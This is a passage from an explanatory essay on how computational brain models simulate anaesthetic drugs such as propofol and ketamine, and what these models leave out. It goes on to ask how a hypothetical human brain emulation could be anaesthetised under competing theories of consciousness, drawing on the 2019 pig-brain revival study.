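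The other comparison used the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Instead of applying a magnetic pulse, the team briefly raised the firing rate in one right frontal region, and repeated this 60 times for each setting. In the wake-like state, the disturbance spread widely and distant regions were still responding late in the response. In the other states, only a few regions responded, mostly straight after the stimulus. PCI was clearly lower with both simulated drugs than in the wake-like state, and slightly lower than in simulated sleep. The team calculated PCI from firing rates, whereas the human measure uses EEG, so the scores shouldn't be compared with the human cutoff of 0.31.

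The simulation's low PCI matches propofol but not ketamine, since Sarasso's volunteers had nearly waking PCI scores while unresponsive on ketamine. The human PCI data that Sacha's team show alongside their simulations come from midazolam, xenon and propofol, not ketamine. Xenon lowers PCI, so the simulation could represent xenon, but the same setting can't also represent ketamine when the two drugs affect PCI so differently in people.

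One possible reason is that the model shortens excitation equally in excitatory and inhibitory neurons, whereas low doses of ketamine may mainly affect the inhibitory ones. A simple test would be to shorten only the excitatory input to inhibitory neurons and see whether the simulated PCI stays high.

### The critique of August 2026

The most thorough criticism of the model comes from a paper co-written by Alain Destexhe, one of the model's four authors. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (August 2026), Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe examine what such a model can establish about a drug's mechanism. They value being able to adjust a synapse's decay time even after so much simplification, but conclude that the whole-brain results support less than they might appear to.

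The first objection is that each simulated drug changes two parameters at once, raising adaptation as well as making inhibition longer or excitation shorter, so the whole-brain results can't be credited to the synaptic change alone. Raising adaptation has some biological basis, because propofol also affects acetylcholine, a transmitter that normally keeps adaptation low, but this isn't propofol's main action. In the simulated patch of 10,000 neurons, the synaptic change was enough to cause slow waves. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show what caused the fall in PCI across 68 regions.

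Running the model with neither change, with longer inhibition only, with stronger adaptation only, and with both could settle how much each change lowers the perturbational complexity index (PCI). If PCI fell as far with stronger adaptation alone as with both changes, the model would have reproduced anaesthesia mostly through a mechanism that isn't propofol's main one.

The second objection is that the simulated propofol increased structure-function coupling more than real propofol did. Sacha's model also has no scale of drug concentration, so nobody can say whether 7 milliseconds corresponds to light sedation or to surgical anaesthesia. *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal* describes other mean-field models that have such a scale, in which one parameter represents the dose and alters excitatory and inhibitory synapses together.

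The third and most fundamental objection is that when a simulation produces the same signal as a brain, the modellers have found a mechanism that could cause the signal, but other mechanisms might cause it too. For example, *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (2025) lists models that generate slow waves through adaptation, through synapses that weaken with use, or through slow inhibition. *EEG slow-wave mediates the fragmentation and coupling of cortical networks* (Wang, Steyn-Ross and colleagues, 2015) describes another route, in which anaesthesia weakens gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons. Sacha's own model produces slow waves in three ways. An operator therefore can't tell from an EEG full of slow waves which parameters produced them.

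Bossard and colleagues also note that the equations for average firing rates work best when neurons fire irregularly and almost independently. In slow waves, neurons become active and fall silent together. The approximation is therefore least justified in the state that represents anaesthesia, although it predicted fairly well where the full network of 10,000 neurons would lose its sustained activity.

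Another simplification is that every region in the model has identical neurons, which matters when simulating a drug. In *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness* (2022), Luppi and colleagues built a model that strengthened inhibition in each region in proportion to its density of GABA-A receptors, as measured by brain scans. *From neurotransmitters to networks* reports that this model matched scans of people under propofol better than versions with a scrambled or uniform receptor map. A realistic simulated dose would probably have to vary between regions, as receptor density does.

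### Models of propofol's rhythms

Sacha's model contains no thalamus, but other researchers have centred their simulations on it. In *Thalamocortical model for a propofol-induced α-rhythm associated with loss of consciousness*, Ching, Cimenser and colleagues (2010) set out to explain the alpha rhythm that propofol produces at the front of the head. Their largest network had only 124 neurons, with 112 in two separate patches of cortex and 12 in a thalamus that connected them. The neurons' electrical currents were more realistic than those in Sacha's model. The team simulated propofol by increasing the peak and duration of inhibitory conductance.

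Without the drug, the simulated EEG had a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second. As inhibition rose to three times its normal level, the rhythm slowed to between 10 and 13 cycles per second and the two patches of cortex synchronized. Stronger inhibition caused these changes by making the thalamus more active. In the thalamus, reticular cells inhibit relay cells, which send signals to the cortex. Stronger inhibition lowers a relay cell's voltage enough to prime currents that make the cell fire a burst when it next receives input from the cortex. The burst excites the reticular cells, which inhibit the relay cell again, and the cycle repeats. The thalamic cells responded at about 11 cycles per second regardless of the input's frequency.

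This conflicts with the idea that anaesthetics simply switch the thalamus off. Brain scans do show reduced thalamic activity under propofol, but Ching's team suggest that scans mainly reflect faster rhythms and could miss this one. They also propose that a thalamus locked into one rhythm can pass on few signals from outside, which would explain why a person stops responding. This mechanism would fit disconnection from the world at least as well as loss of experience.

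Soplata, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, found that a simulated thalamus of 100 neurons could sustain the alpha rhythm without any cortex. They also varied the general level of excitation and a current that helps relay cells recover from inhibition, each across its natural range. Neither change produced a lasting alpha rhythm until they strengthened inhibition as well, so propofol's effect on GABA-A receptors is essential in this model.

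The two groups simulate the same drug with very different numbers. If the size of an inhibitory event is roughly its peak multiplied by its decay time, the comparison looks like this:

| Simulated propofol | Peak of inhibition | Decay time | Inhibition per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacha and colleagues | Unchanged | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Soplata and colleagues, low dose | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Soplata and colleagues, high dose | × 3 | × 3 | × 9 |

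Some of this gap reflects the different neurons in the two models and the different rhythms the researchers wanted to explain. The gap also means that researchers can't simply copy a propofol setting from one model to another, because a value that barely affects one network may silence another.

Neither Ching's model nor Soplata's first one generates slow waves. Soplata's team imposed them on the thalamus from outside, and found that the general level of excitation determined whether alpha activity coincided with the waves' peaks or troughs. In people, that timing changes as the dose rises. *Rapid thalamocortical network switching mediated by cortical synchronization underlies propofol-induced EEG signatures* (Soplata, Adam and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model that combines cortex, thalamus and the influence of the brainstem, and produces both rhythms. Its network switches every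 few seconds between continuous alpha activity in the thalamus and alpha activity broken up by silences, and spends a larger share of its time in the second state at higher doses. So a simulated brain may not stay in one state even when its settings are constant.

Another model, which Kordas describes, needs two separate changes to move the alpha rhythm from the back of the head to the front. Weakening one current silences the thalamic cells that produce the normal rhythm, and strengthening inhibition creates the new rhythm in circuits linked to the frontal cortex.

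Soplata and colleagues say it is unknown which of propofol's rhythms, if any, cause unconsciousness and which merely accompany it. A simulation that reproduced the EEG perfectly would not answer that question.

### What each level of detail leaves out

Models of anaesthesia range from abstract oscillators to simulated neurons with dozens of currents. A model's level of detail determines which drug effects it can represent.

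| Level | What the modeller can change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled oscillators | How strongly the oscillators pull on one another | Neurons and synapses |
| Average activity of each region | Decay times and adaptation | Individual neurons and their spikes |
| Networks of point neurons | Currents and synapses of each cell | Dendrites |
| Neurons with two compartments | The link between a dendrite and the cell body | The dendrite's many branches |

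*Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* reports that one of the simplest kinds of model, a set of coupled oscillators, reproduced many of the changes in how people's brain signals synchronise under propofol. But the model's "coupling strength" has no specified biological meaning, so we can't use it to work out what to change in a synapse.

Point neurons have synapses but no dendrites, so they can't reproduce the uncoupling of dendrites from cell bodies that Suzuki and Larkum found. In 2025, *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics capturing brain-state specific apical-amplification* introduced a neuron with a separate compartment for the apical dendrite. In one of its modes, the dendrite is isolated from the cell body. The extra compartment requires very little additional computation, and its designers hope to build networks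 that behave like a cortex in wakefulness, non-REM sleep and REM sleep. If such a network could reproduce an equivalent of Suzuki and Larkum's result, researchers could compare the effects of uncoupled dendrites and longer inhibition, separately and together.

Even a detailed model may leave out the part of the brain that a particular drug acts on. Ching's model neurons have several realistic currents, but their only excitatory synapses use fast AMPA receptors, so the model lacks NMDA receptors, ketamine's main target. Sacha's model merges AMPA and NMDA currents into a single excitatory current, so a modeller can weaken that current but can't block only one of the two receptors.

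The synapses in Sacha's model also have fixed strengths, so the simulated cortex can't learn and has no memory for a drug to block. It has no muscles to paralyse and no senses to cut off, only random input from outside. The model therefore can't help decide between the three views of what anaesthetics do. For example, someone who thinks propofol leaves experience intact and erases the memory of it could accept every result from the model.

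### Simulated unconsciousness

Sacha and colleagues call the altered settings "simulated unconscious states" because the simulation shows slow waves and a low PCI, which often go with unresponsiveness in humans. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, explain that modellers compare simulations with "signatures" of consciousness, external measurements that don't rely on what a person reports. They add that nobody knows whether consciousness can exist in physical systems other than brains.

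None of the modellers claims that a simulation felt anything before the simulated drug or stopped feeling anything after it. There is no good reason to think that 204 changing numbers, or a network of 124 neurons, had any experience. The wake-like model still gives a high PCI by its own standard. A patient's high score is evidence of experience because human brains are already known to be capable of it, so the same inference doesn't apply to a simple simulation.

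### How far brain emulation has got

By late 2026, nobody had emulated a human brain. The large simulations that Bossard and colleagues describe each have some of what an emulation would need. BAAIWorm connects a detailed model of a roundworm's circuit for sensing and moving to a simulated body in a simulated environment. For the fruit fly, researchers have used a map of the adult brain's wiring to build a simulation of about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It treats each neuron as a single point and uses the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which in its standard form has no adaptation current that could be raised to reproduce anaesthesia.

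The human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a million billion synapses, 20 million times as many synapses as the fly simulation. The human simulation that Bossard and colleagues single out covers one hemisphere of the cortex, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. It combines layered columns of neurons with long-range connections based on scans, but doesn't reproduce any particular person's synapses.

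Such simulations are also slow. The hemisphere model needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity. If all the cores work at once, that takes about 16 minutes, some 90 times slower than a living brain. At that speed, simulating an hour-long gallbladder operation would take almost four days. A more detailed model of part of a rat's cortex is slower still, taking about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity on clusters with 120 processors.

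To emulate a particular person, someone would have to measure or infer how long each inhibitory current lasts and how strongly each neuron adapts in that person's brain. A wiring map shows only which neurons connect, and faster computers wouldn't supply the missing values. Sacha and colleagues took their basic neuron settings from recordings of cortical cells and used the same settings in all 68 regions. Without the person's own values, an operator who wanted to lengthen inhibition by 40% wouldn't know the normal duration to start from.

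## What an anaesthetic for an emulated brain would have to switch off

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg suggested that researchers could protect emulated animals by giving them virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. He also predicted that people would disagree about whether software can suffer and would find no easy way to prove it. But an anaesthetic has to do more than relieve pain, since an emulated patient who felt none could still be awake and frightened.

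Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for treating emulated animals. As the bioethics site BioEdge quotes it, the principle is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's tail. Sandberg accepts that evidence could count against this assumption, and gives two examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. If the simulated electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, the simulation would be a poor copy. If the activity looked like an epileptic seizure, the emulation would probably not be conscious, although he finds that case more worrying.

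Both examples are also the kind of evidence people use to judge real animals. By analogy, an emulated rat on simulated propofol has whatever experience a real rat has on propofol, and nobody is sure what that is. The principle gives little guidance about changes that no living animal could undergo, such as freezing every synapse in the brain at once.

Sandberg expects virtual painkillers to work much better than real ones, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Ars Technica objects that pain may not be the only way an animal suffers. The objection is even stronger for people, because among patients who remember being awake during surgery, more were distressed by paralysis than by pain.

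### What each change could leave running

Suppose someone has emulated the woman who had her gallbladder out and wants to work on the emulation without her feeling anything. The operator could try to switch off several things.

| Target | Parameters changed | Human case it copies | Experience that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory input | Strength of the synapses that carry signals in from the simulated senses | Dreaming under light propofol | Dreams, thoughts and memories |
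| Motor output | Strength of the synapses between nerves and simulated muscles | Curare | Full awareness, with no way to answer |
| Memory writing | Rate at which synapses change with use | Midazolam | Pain and fear that she later forgets |
| Pain signals | Strength of the synapses in the spinal pain pathways | A local anaesthetic | Fear, pressure and voices |
| Unpleasantness of pain | Strength of connections in the cingulate cortex, or simulated opioid receptors | Morphine | Pain that she doesn't mind, and fear without pain |
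| Large-scale integration | Duration of inhibition, adaptation, or strength of long-range connections | Surgical doses of propofol | Possibly dreams, or something faint and fragmentary |

Cutting off the senses would do little to stop experience, since people dream every night with little sensory input. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* argues that an emulated brain couldn't function properly without an emulated body and surroundings, which may be true over months. Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, distinguish two possibilities: a brain might need sensory input at every moment to be conscious, or only while it develops. They find the first claim too restrictive, and an emulation of an adult would already have the results of normal development.

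If the emulated woman were dreaming when her senses were cut off, she might not notice. If she were awake, she would suddenly be unable to see, hear or feel herself breathing, which could be terrifying. The operator would therefore need to make her unconscious first. Cutting off her senses would then add protection in case she regained consciousness.

Disconnecting the simulated muscles would not protect the emulated person from any experience, and the danger is that an operator could do something similar by accident. If the operator adjusts a simulated drug until the emulation lies still and stops answering, the resulting setting may mainly silence the motor cortex. If the operator instead chooses whichever setting produces the fewest complaints afterwards, that setting may only block memory, since this would prevent complaints just as well as ending experience.

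Emulation also allows more complete forgetting than any amnesic drug. The operator could save her state before the procedure and restore it afterwards, leaving no trace of the procedure in her brain. Sandberg mentions people who might volunteer an emulation of themselves for painful or lethal experiments on the understanding that a backup would replace the suffering copy. He regards it as an open question whether that is moral. Restoring the backup, like giving an amnesic, would remove the memory of the suffering but would not prevent the suffering.

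Silencing pain is a benefit, but the operator would have to choose where to do it. Blocking the simulated spinal pathways would stop signals from an injury, but not pain that begins in the brain, as pain in a missing limb seems to. Long and Resnik, writing about brains that researchers keep alive outside the body, instead consider a cingulotomy, in which a surgeon destroys a small part of the cingulate cortex to reduce the distress that pain causes. In living patients the benefit can wear off. In an emulation, an operator could weaken that region's connections and restore them exactly.

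Long and Resnik also suggest opioids, because an isolated brain might suffer from loneliness or boredom. They warn that opioids can cause nausea and withdrawal, which a brain with no means of reporting could suffer without anyone knowing. The operator of an emulation could limit a simulated opioid to receptors in chosen regions. But the opioid would still only improve an emulation's experience, which would not be enough if it needed an anaesthetic because something frightening was about to happen.

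Breaking up integration is the only change in the table aimed at experience itself, but it is also the least well defined. Propofol changes both long-range communication and local circuits, and Bossard and colleagues describe a model's synaptic settings as effective simplifications, which don't correspond one-to-one with molecules. An operator who wanted to end experience would have to decide which kind of integration to break, which depends on what experience requires.

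### What the main theories of consciousness require

According to global workspace theories, a person becomes conscious of something when information about it wins a competition for access to a network that broadcasts it throughout the brain. Long and Resnik describe Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's version, in which a signal crosses a threshold and "ignites" activity across widely separated regions, especially in the frontal and parietal cortex. An anaesthetic would have to prevent this ignition, and weakening the long-range excitatory connections might be enough. The operator could check by playing a sound and seeing how far the response spread. The operator would also have to check spontaneous activity, because a dream could occupy the workspace without any outside sound.

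On higher-order theories, seeing a blue cat is a conscious experience only if the brain also represents that it is seeing a blue cat. Many supporters place this second representation in the prefrontal cortex, so an operator who accepted their view might silence only that part of the simulated brain. That would be a serious risk, because large frontal injuries alone don't make people unconscious. If the theory were wrong, the emulated woman might still feel everything but be unable to reflect on it or report it.

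Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed from work on vision, requires less for experience. Signals sweep forward through the sensory areas and then return from higher areas to lower ones. Lamme argues that this exchange produces experience even if it stays within the sensory cortex and the person can't report it. An anaesthetic would therefore have to stop local feedback as well as long-range communication. Surgical doses of propofol may not stop local feedback completely, since neurons within a small region stay coordinated during the active part of each slow wave.

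These theories make different predictions about what would happen if the operator removed every connection between cortical regions more than a few centimetres apart but left the local circuits intact. Global workspace theories imply that experience would end, because information could no longer spread between distant regions. Most higher-order theories imply the same, because the prefrontal cortex would lose contact with the senses. On recurrent processing theory, the visual cortex might go on having visual experiences by itself. To end experience according to all three theories, the operator would have to stop the local feedback too. That might leave little activity of any kind, because cortical neurons receive so much of their input from their neighbours.

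Under integrated information theory (IIT), by contrast, a conventional computer would lack consciousness even if it ran a flawless simulation of a human brain, according to the view of Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reported in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The theory concerns the physical causes and effects within a system. One neuron in a brain acts directly on another, whereas simulated neurons are numbers in memory that a processor fetches, updates and writes back. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that, whatever software it ran, the computer would probably break down into many parts with hardly any causal structure instead of forming a single causal entity.

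If that is right, the emulated woman would feel nothing before, during or after the simulated drug. Making inhibition last longer would change a number in memory but leave the chips connected as they were. However, *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. In such a machine, physical circuits would act as neurons and the duration of inhibition would be a property of those circuits, so an anaesthetic would have something to switch off.

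IIT is too contested to justify leaving the anaesthetic out. According to the "unfolding argument", which Long and Resnik discuss, two networks can behave identically but have very different amounts of integrated information. IIT then implies that one is conscious and the other isn't, though no behavioural experiment could tell them apart. Supporters answer that consciousness depends on what a system is, so behaviour can't settle the question. Giving an anaesthetic to an emulation on an ordinary computer wastes some effort if IIT is true, but withholding it could cause a great deal of suffering if IIT is false. Long and Resnik recommend precautions that need little effort relative to the possible harm, even when the theory behind them is doubtful, and simulating an anaesthetic would often need little.

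### Exact doses, complete records and saved states

An anaesthetist estimates how much propofol has reached a patient's brain, but the operator of an emulated brain would know the dose exactly, having entered it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that the computer advances a simulation in small time steps, and that the software lets people read the brain's state between steps and feed in stimuli.

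Reading the emulation's state would improve on the isolated forearm technique. The operator could disconnect every simulated muscle and still see whether commands to squeeze reached the motor neurons that control the hand. This would make it easy to detect an emulated patient who heard the request and tried to obey, but a patient who heard it and had no impulse to act would still be hard to detect, because no variable in the simulation directly records whether the patient is having an experience.

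Saved states may be the greatest advantage. The operator could start 20 copies from the same moment, give each a different dose, and find the doses at which she stops trying to obey, stops forming memories and stops producing large-scale activity. In patients, the order of the doses and the time between them complicate such comparisons. Each saved state would take up 8 petabytes, or 8,000 terabytes, if it held one 64-bit number for each of the brain's million billion synapses. Linssen and Koene mention models that use only 8 bits, which would reduce this to 1 petabyte.

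The operator could recreate an episode without storing every moment of it, by running the emulation again from the same starting state with the same inputs and random numbers. The computer would have to do the arithmetic in the same order, because tiny rounding differences could eventually change which neurons fire.

Copies would also help with dreams that begin as a drug wears off, because an operator could restore the normal parameters in a single step. Some effects would last slightly longer, but an adaptation current that fades with a time constant of half a second would fall to about 2% of its initial strength after two seconds. The operator could then ask the copy what she had been experiencing. The operator could cover the whole period by waking one copy after a minute of the drug, another after two minutes and so on, without disturbing the copy that stayed under. A dream story that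 grew longer from copy to copy would be hard to explain as something invented on waking.

All of this assumes that the emulation reacts to the drug as the original brain would. Linssen and Koene point out that modellers build a model for a particular range of uses and can't count on it outside that range. An emulation that talks and remembers like the original might still lack whatever propofol acts on. To check, researchers could give the person propofol before the scan, record her EEG and the dose at which she stopped responding, and see whether the emulation matched. A mismatch would be a clear warning, but a match would be less conclusive because different changes can produce the same EEG.

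### A test with three copies

This experiment is hypothetical, since nobody has a human emulation. An operator saves an emulated woman's state while she is awake and comfortable, then starts three copies. Each hears the same ten-minute story and, four minutes in, feels an ice cube in her right palm. The operator uses ice instead of a scalpel because one copy will be fully awake.

1. The first copy receives no drug.
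2. The second receives a simulated dose of propofol for the whole ten minutes.
3. The third receives the same dose, with memory writing left intact.

The operator then restores the normal settings and asks each copy what she remembers. The first copy should describe the story and the ice. If she can't, something is wrong with the emulation or the questions. The second copy will probably remember nothing, as is usual after surgery, and her answer will be just as uninformative as a patient's. The third copy is used to test whether the second had an experience and forgot it.

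Leaving memory intact is difficult because propofol blocks memory by increasing inhibition, not through a separate mechanism that the operator could turn off. If the operator removed the drug from the hippocampus, the third copy's brain would behave differently from the second's, so her report would no longer be about the state the second copy was in.

The operator could get round this by running the second and third copies with their synapses fixed, and calculating separately how the third copy's synapses would have changed under a more sensitive learning rule. The computer would add those changes only after the ten minutes were over. Until then, the two copies would fire spike for spike the same, a closer match than any experiment on people could achieve. If experience depends on that activity, either both copies would have it or neither would.

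If the third copy says she felt something cold, that would not prove the drug left her conscious. Neurons in the hippocampus of patients under propofol responded differently to nouns and verbs, even though those patients may not have consciously heard the words. A sensitive learning rule could store the results of processing that nobody experienced, and she would later recall them as if she had experienced them. The operator could even add the same synaptic changes to a copy that had been paused throughout, and that copy would probably remember the ice too.

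If she remembers nothing, the new learning rule may have failed to store an experience. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the drugged copies felt the ice. Let *f* be the chance that the third copy would fail to report it if she had felt it, and *s* the chance that she would report it if she hadn't. Then

P(felt it | report) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*s*],

P(felt it | no report) = *pf* / [*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)].

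The table starts from *p* = 50% and uses invented values for the rest.

| Copy | *f* | *s* | Probability after a report | Probability after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy, memory blocked | 95% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Third copy, storing little except experience | 20% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Third copy, also storing much that she didn't experience | 20% | 50% | 62% | 29% |

With a good learning rule, the third copy's silence would be far more informative than the second's. The operator could estimate *f* by giving other copies a lighter dose, at which they could still hold a conversation, and checking how much of the conversation they remembered under the new rule. This estimate would be rough, because memory might work less well at the full dose. Estimating *s* is harder because it requires copies that process the stimulus but certainly don't experience it, and nobody knows how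 to identify such a copy without already having the answer.

Running a thousand copies wouldn't solve this. They would all give the same report if they used identical random numbers. Varying the numbers would show the operator how often she reports the ice, but if the learning rule stores processing that was never experienced, every copy would be misled in the same way.

The test also can't establish that any of the copies, including the undrugged one, feels anything. Sandberg hopes that researchers will start to learn something philosophically relevant once they can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of a woman who says she is conscious will say so too, and Tononi and Koch would expect the same answer from an emulation that felt nothing. The three copies can show only whether the drug removes the activity that leads to a report of experience.

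### The pig brains of 2019

Researchers have already had to plan for a brain that might wake up with no way of showing it. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) reports on 32 pig brains from a slaughterhouse. Four hours after the pigs died, the Yale team connected the brains' arteries to a pump and circulated a blood substitute for six hours. The brains began to use oxygen and glucose again, and their blood vessels widened in response to a drug. Electrodes on the surface showed a flat line throughout.

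The fluid contained drugs that block neural activity. One was lamotrigine, an anti-seizure medicine, according to WNYC's *Scientists Restore Some Function In The Brains Of Dead Pigs* (2019). When the team cut slices from the hippocampus and washed the fluid out, individual neurons could fire, so the flat line didn't mean that all the cells were dead.

Accounts differ on why the team added the blockers. Greshko (2019), in *Pig brains partially revived hours after death*, presents them as a precaution against the brains waking up that also had the benefit of resting the cells. Stephen Latham, a bioethicist on the team, told WNYC that the researchers expected inactive cells to survive better. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* gives the same reason, adding that firing uses a lot of energy and can damage neurons. Preserving the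 cells seems to have been at least as important as preventing consciousness, but the blockers could do both.

As a further precaution, the team monitored the brains continuously and was ready to give anaesthetics and cool the tissue if organised activity appeared, but none did. Nobody ran the experiment without the blockers, so it is unknown whether the blockers kept the brains silent or whether four hours without oxygen had already silenced them.

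Koch told Scientific American that he was very confident the brains had no consciousness. Long and Resnik broadly agree that mainstream theories support this, but they would give an anaesthetic throughout any such experiment, mainly because Penrose and Hameroff might be right about quantum processes in microtubules, which surface electrodes wouldn't detect. They admit that an anaesthetic could fail unnoticed, because the brain might become tolerant to it or the dose might be wrong. If the neurons are already silent, adding an anaesthetic protects against little except the possibility that Penrose and Hameroff's speculative theory is right.

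The Yale team's standard is more useful to an emulation's operator than its choice of drugs. The researchers intended to use anaesthetics to keep the recording flat, a much stricter target than the slow waves of ordinary surgery. An operator could enforce the same standard better, because a program could check every simulated neuron at each step instead of relying on surface electrodes, and stop the run as soon as activity began to spread.

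### Imitating surgery or stopping all firing

A simulated surgical dose would leave the operator with almost every doubt that anaesthetists have about surgical patients, including whether the emulated person was dreaming or might briefly wake. The operator would also have to wonder whether the simulated drug had the same effects as the real one.

A dose that stopped all firing would avoid most of these problems. The operator could raise every simulated neuron's firing threshold above any voltage its inputs could produce. Firing would stop almost at once, but the program would go on calculating voltages, chemical reactions and any other slow processes the emulation included. No signal could reach a workspace, return to a sensory area or represent another mental state, so experience would end according to all three theories that allow an emulation on an ordinary computer to have experiences.

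IIT might give a different answer for a silicon brain with the right physical structure. Long and Resnik note that because the theory concerns causes and effects, it is less clear that a brain whose neurons aren't firing has no experience. Tononi has argued that silent neurons can contribute to experience, but only if they are still able to fire. On that view, disabling the silicon neurons by raising their firing threshold, much as the blockers did in the pig brains, would be safer than just leaving them quiet.

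Anaesthetists rarely go as far as a flat EEG, because very deep anaesthesia can lower a patient's blood pressure dangerously and slow her recovery. These reasons hardly apply to an emulation, whose operator can hold the simulated blood pressure steady or leave out blood altogether. But living neurons that go without input for a day or more tend to strengthen their remaining excitatory synapses, so a sufficiently detailed emulation silenced for that long might be prone to seizures when the operator lowered the threshold again. The operator could restore a saved state and try again, but would lose any repairs made since it was saved.

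Silencing the neurons is therefore safer for work that doesn't need them to fire, such as correcting errors in the wiring or replacing a faulty model of a synapse. For much of that work, the operator might as well pause the program. Testing whether a repaired circuit carries signals properly does require firing, so an operator might be tempted to use a simulated surgical dose instead.

It would often be better to silence most of the emulated brain and run only the circuit being tested, feeding it signals recorded earlier while the emulation was awake. Neuroscientists already study living slices of human cortex in a dish. *Human brain slice cultures* considers these slices very unlikely to be conscious, because they lack long-range connections and the loops between cortex and thalamus. A small simulated circuit would lack them too. The argument weakens as the circuit grows, and if recurrent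 processing theory is right, a working piece of visual cortex might be enough for some experience. The operator would therefore have reason to keep the active region small and the test short.
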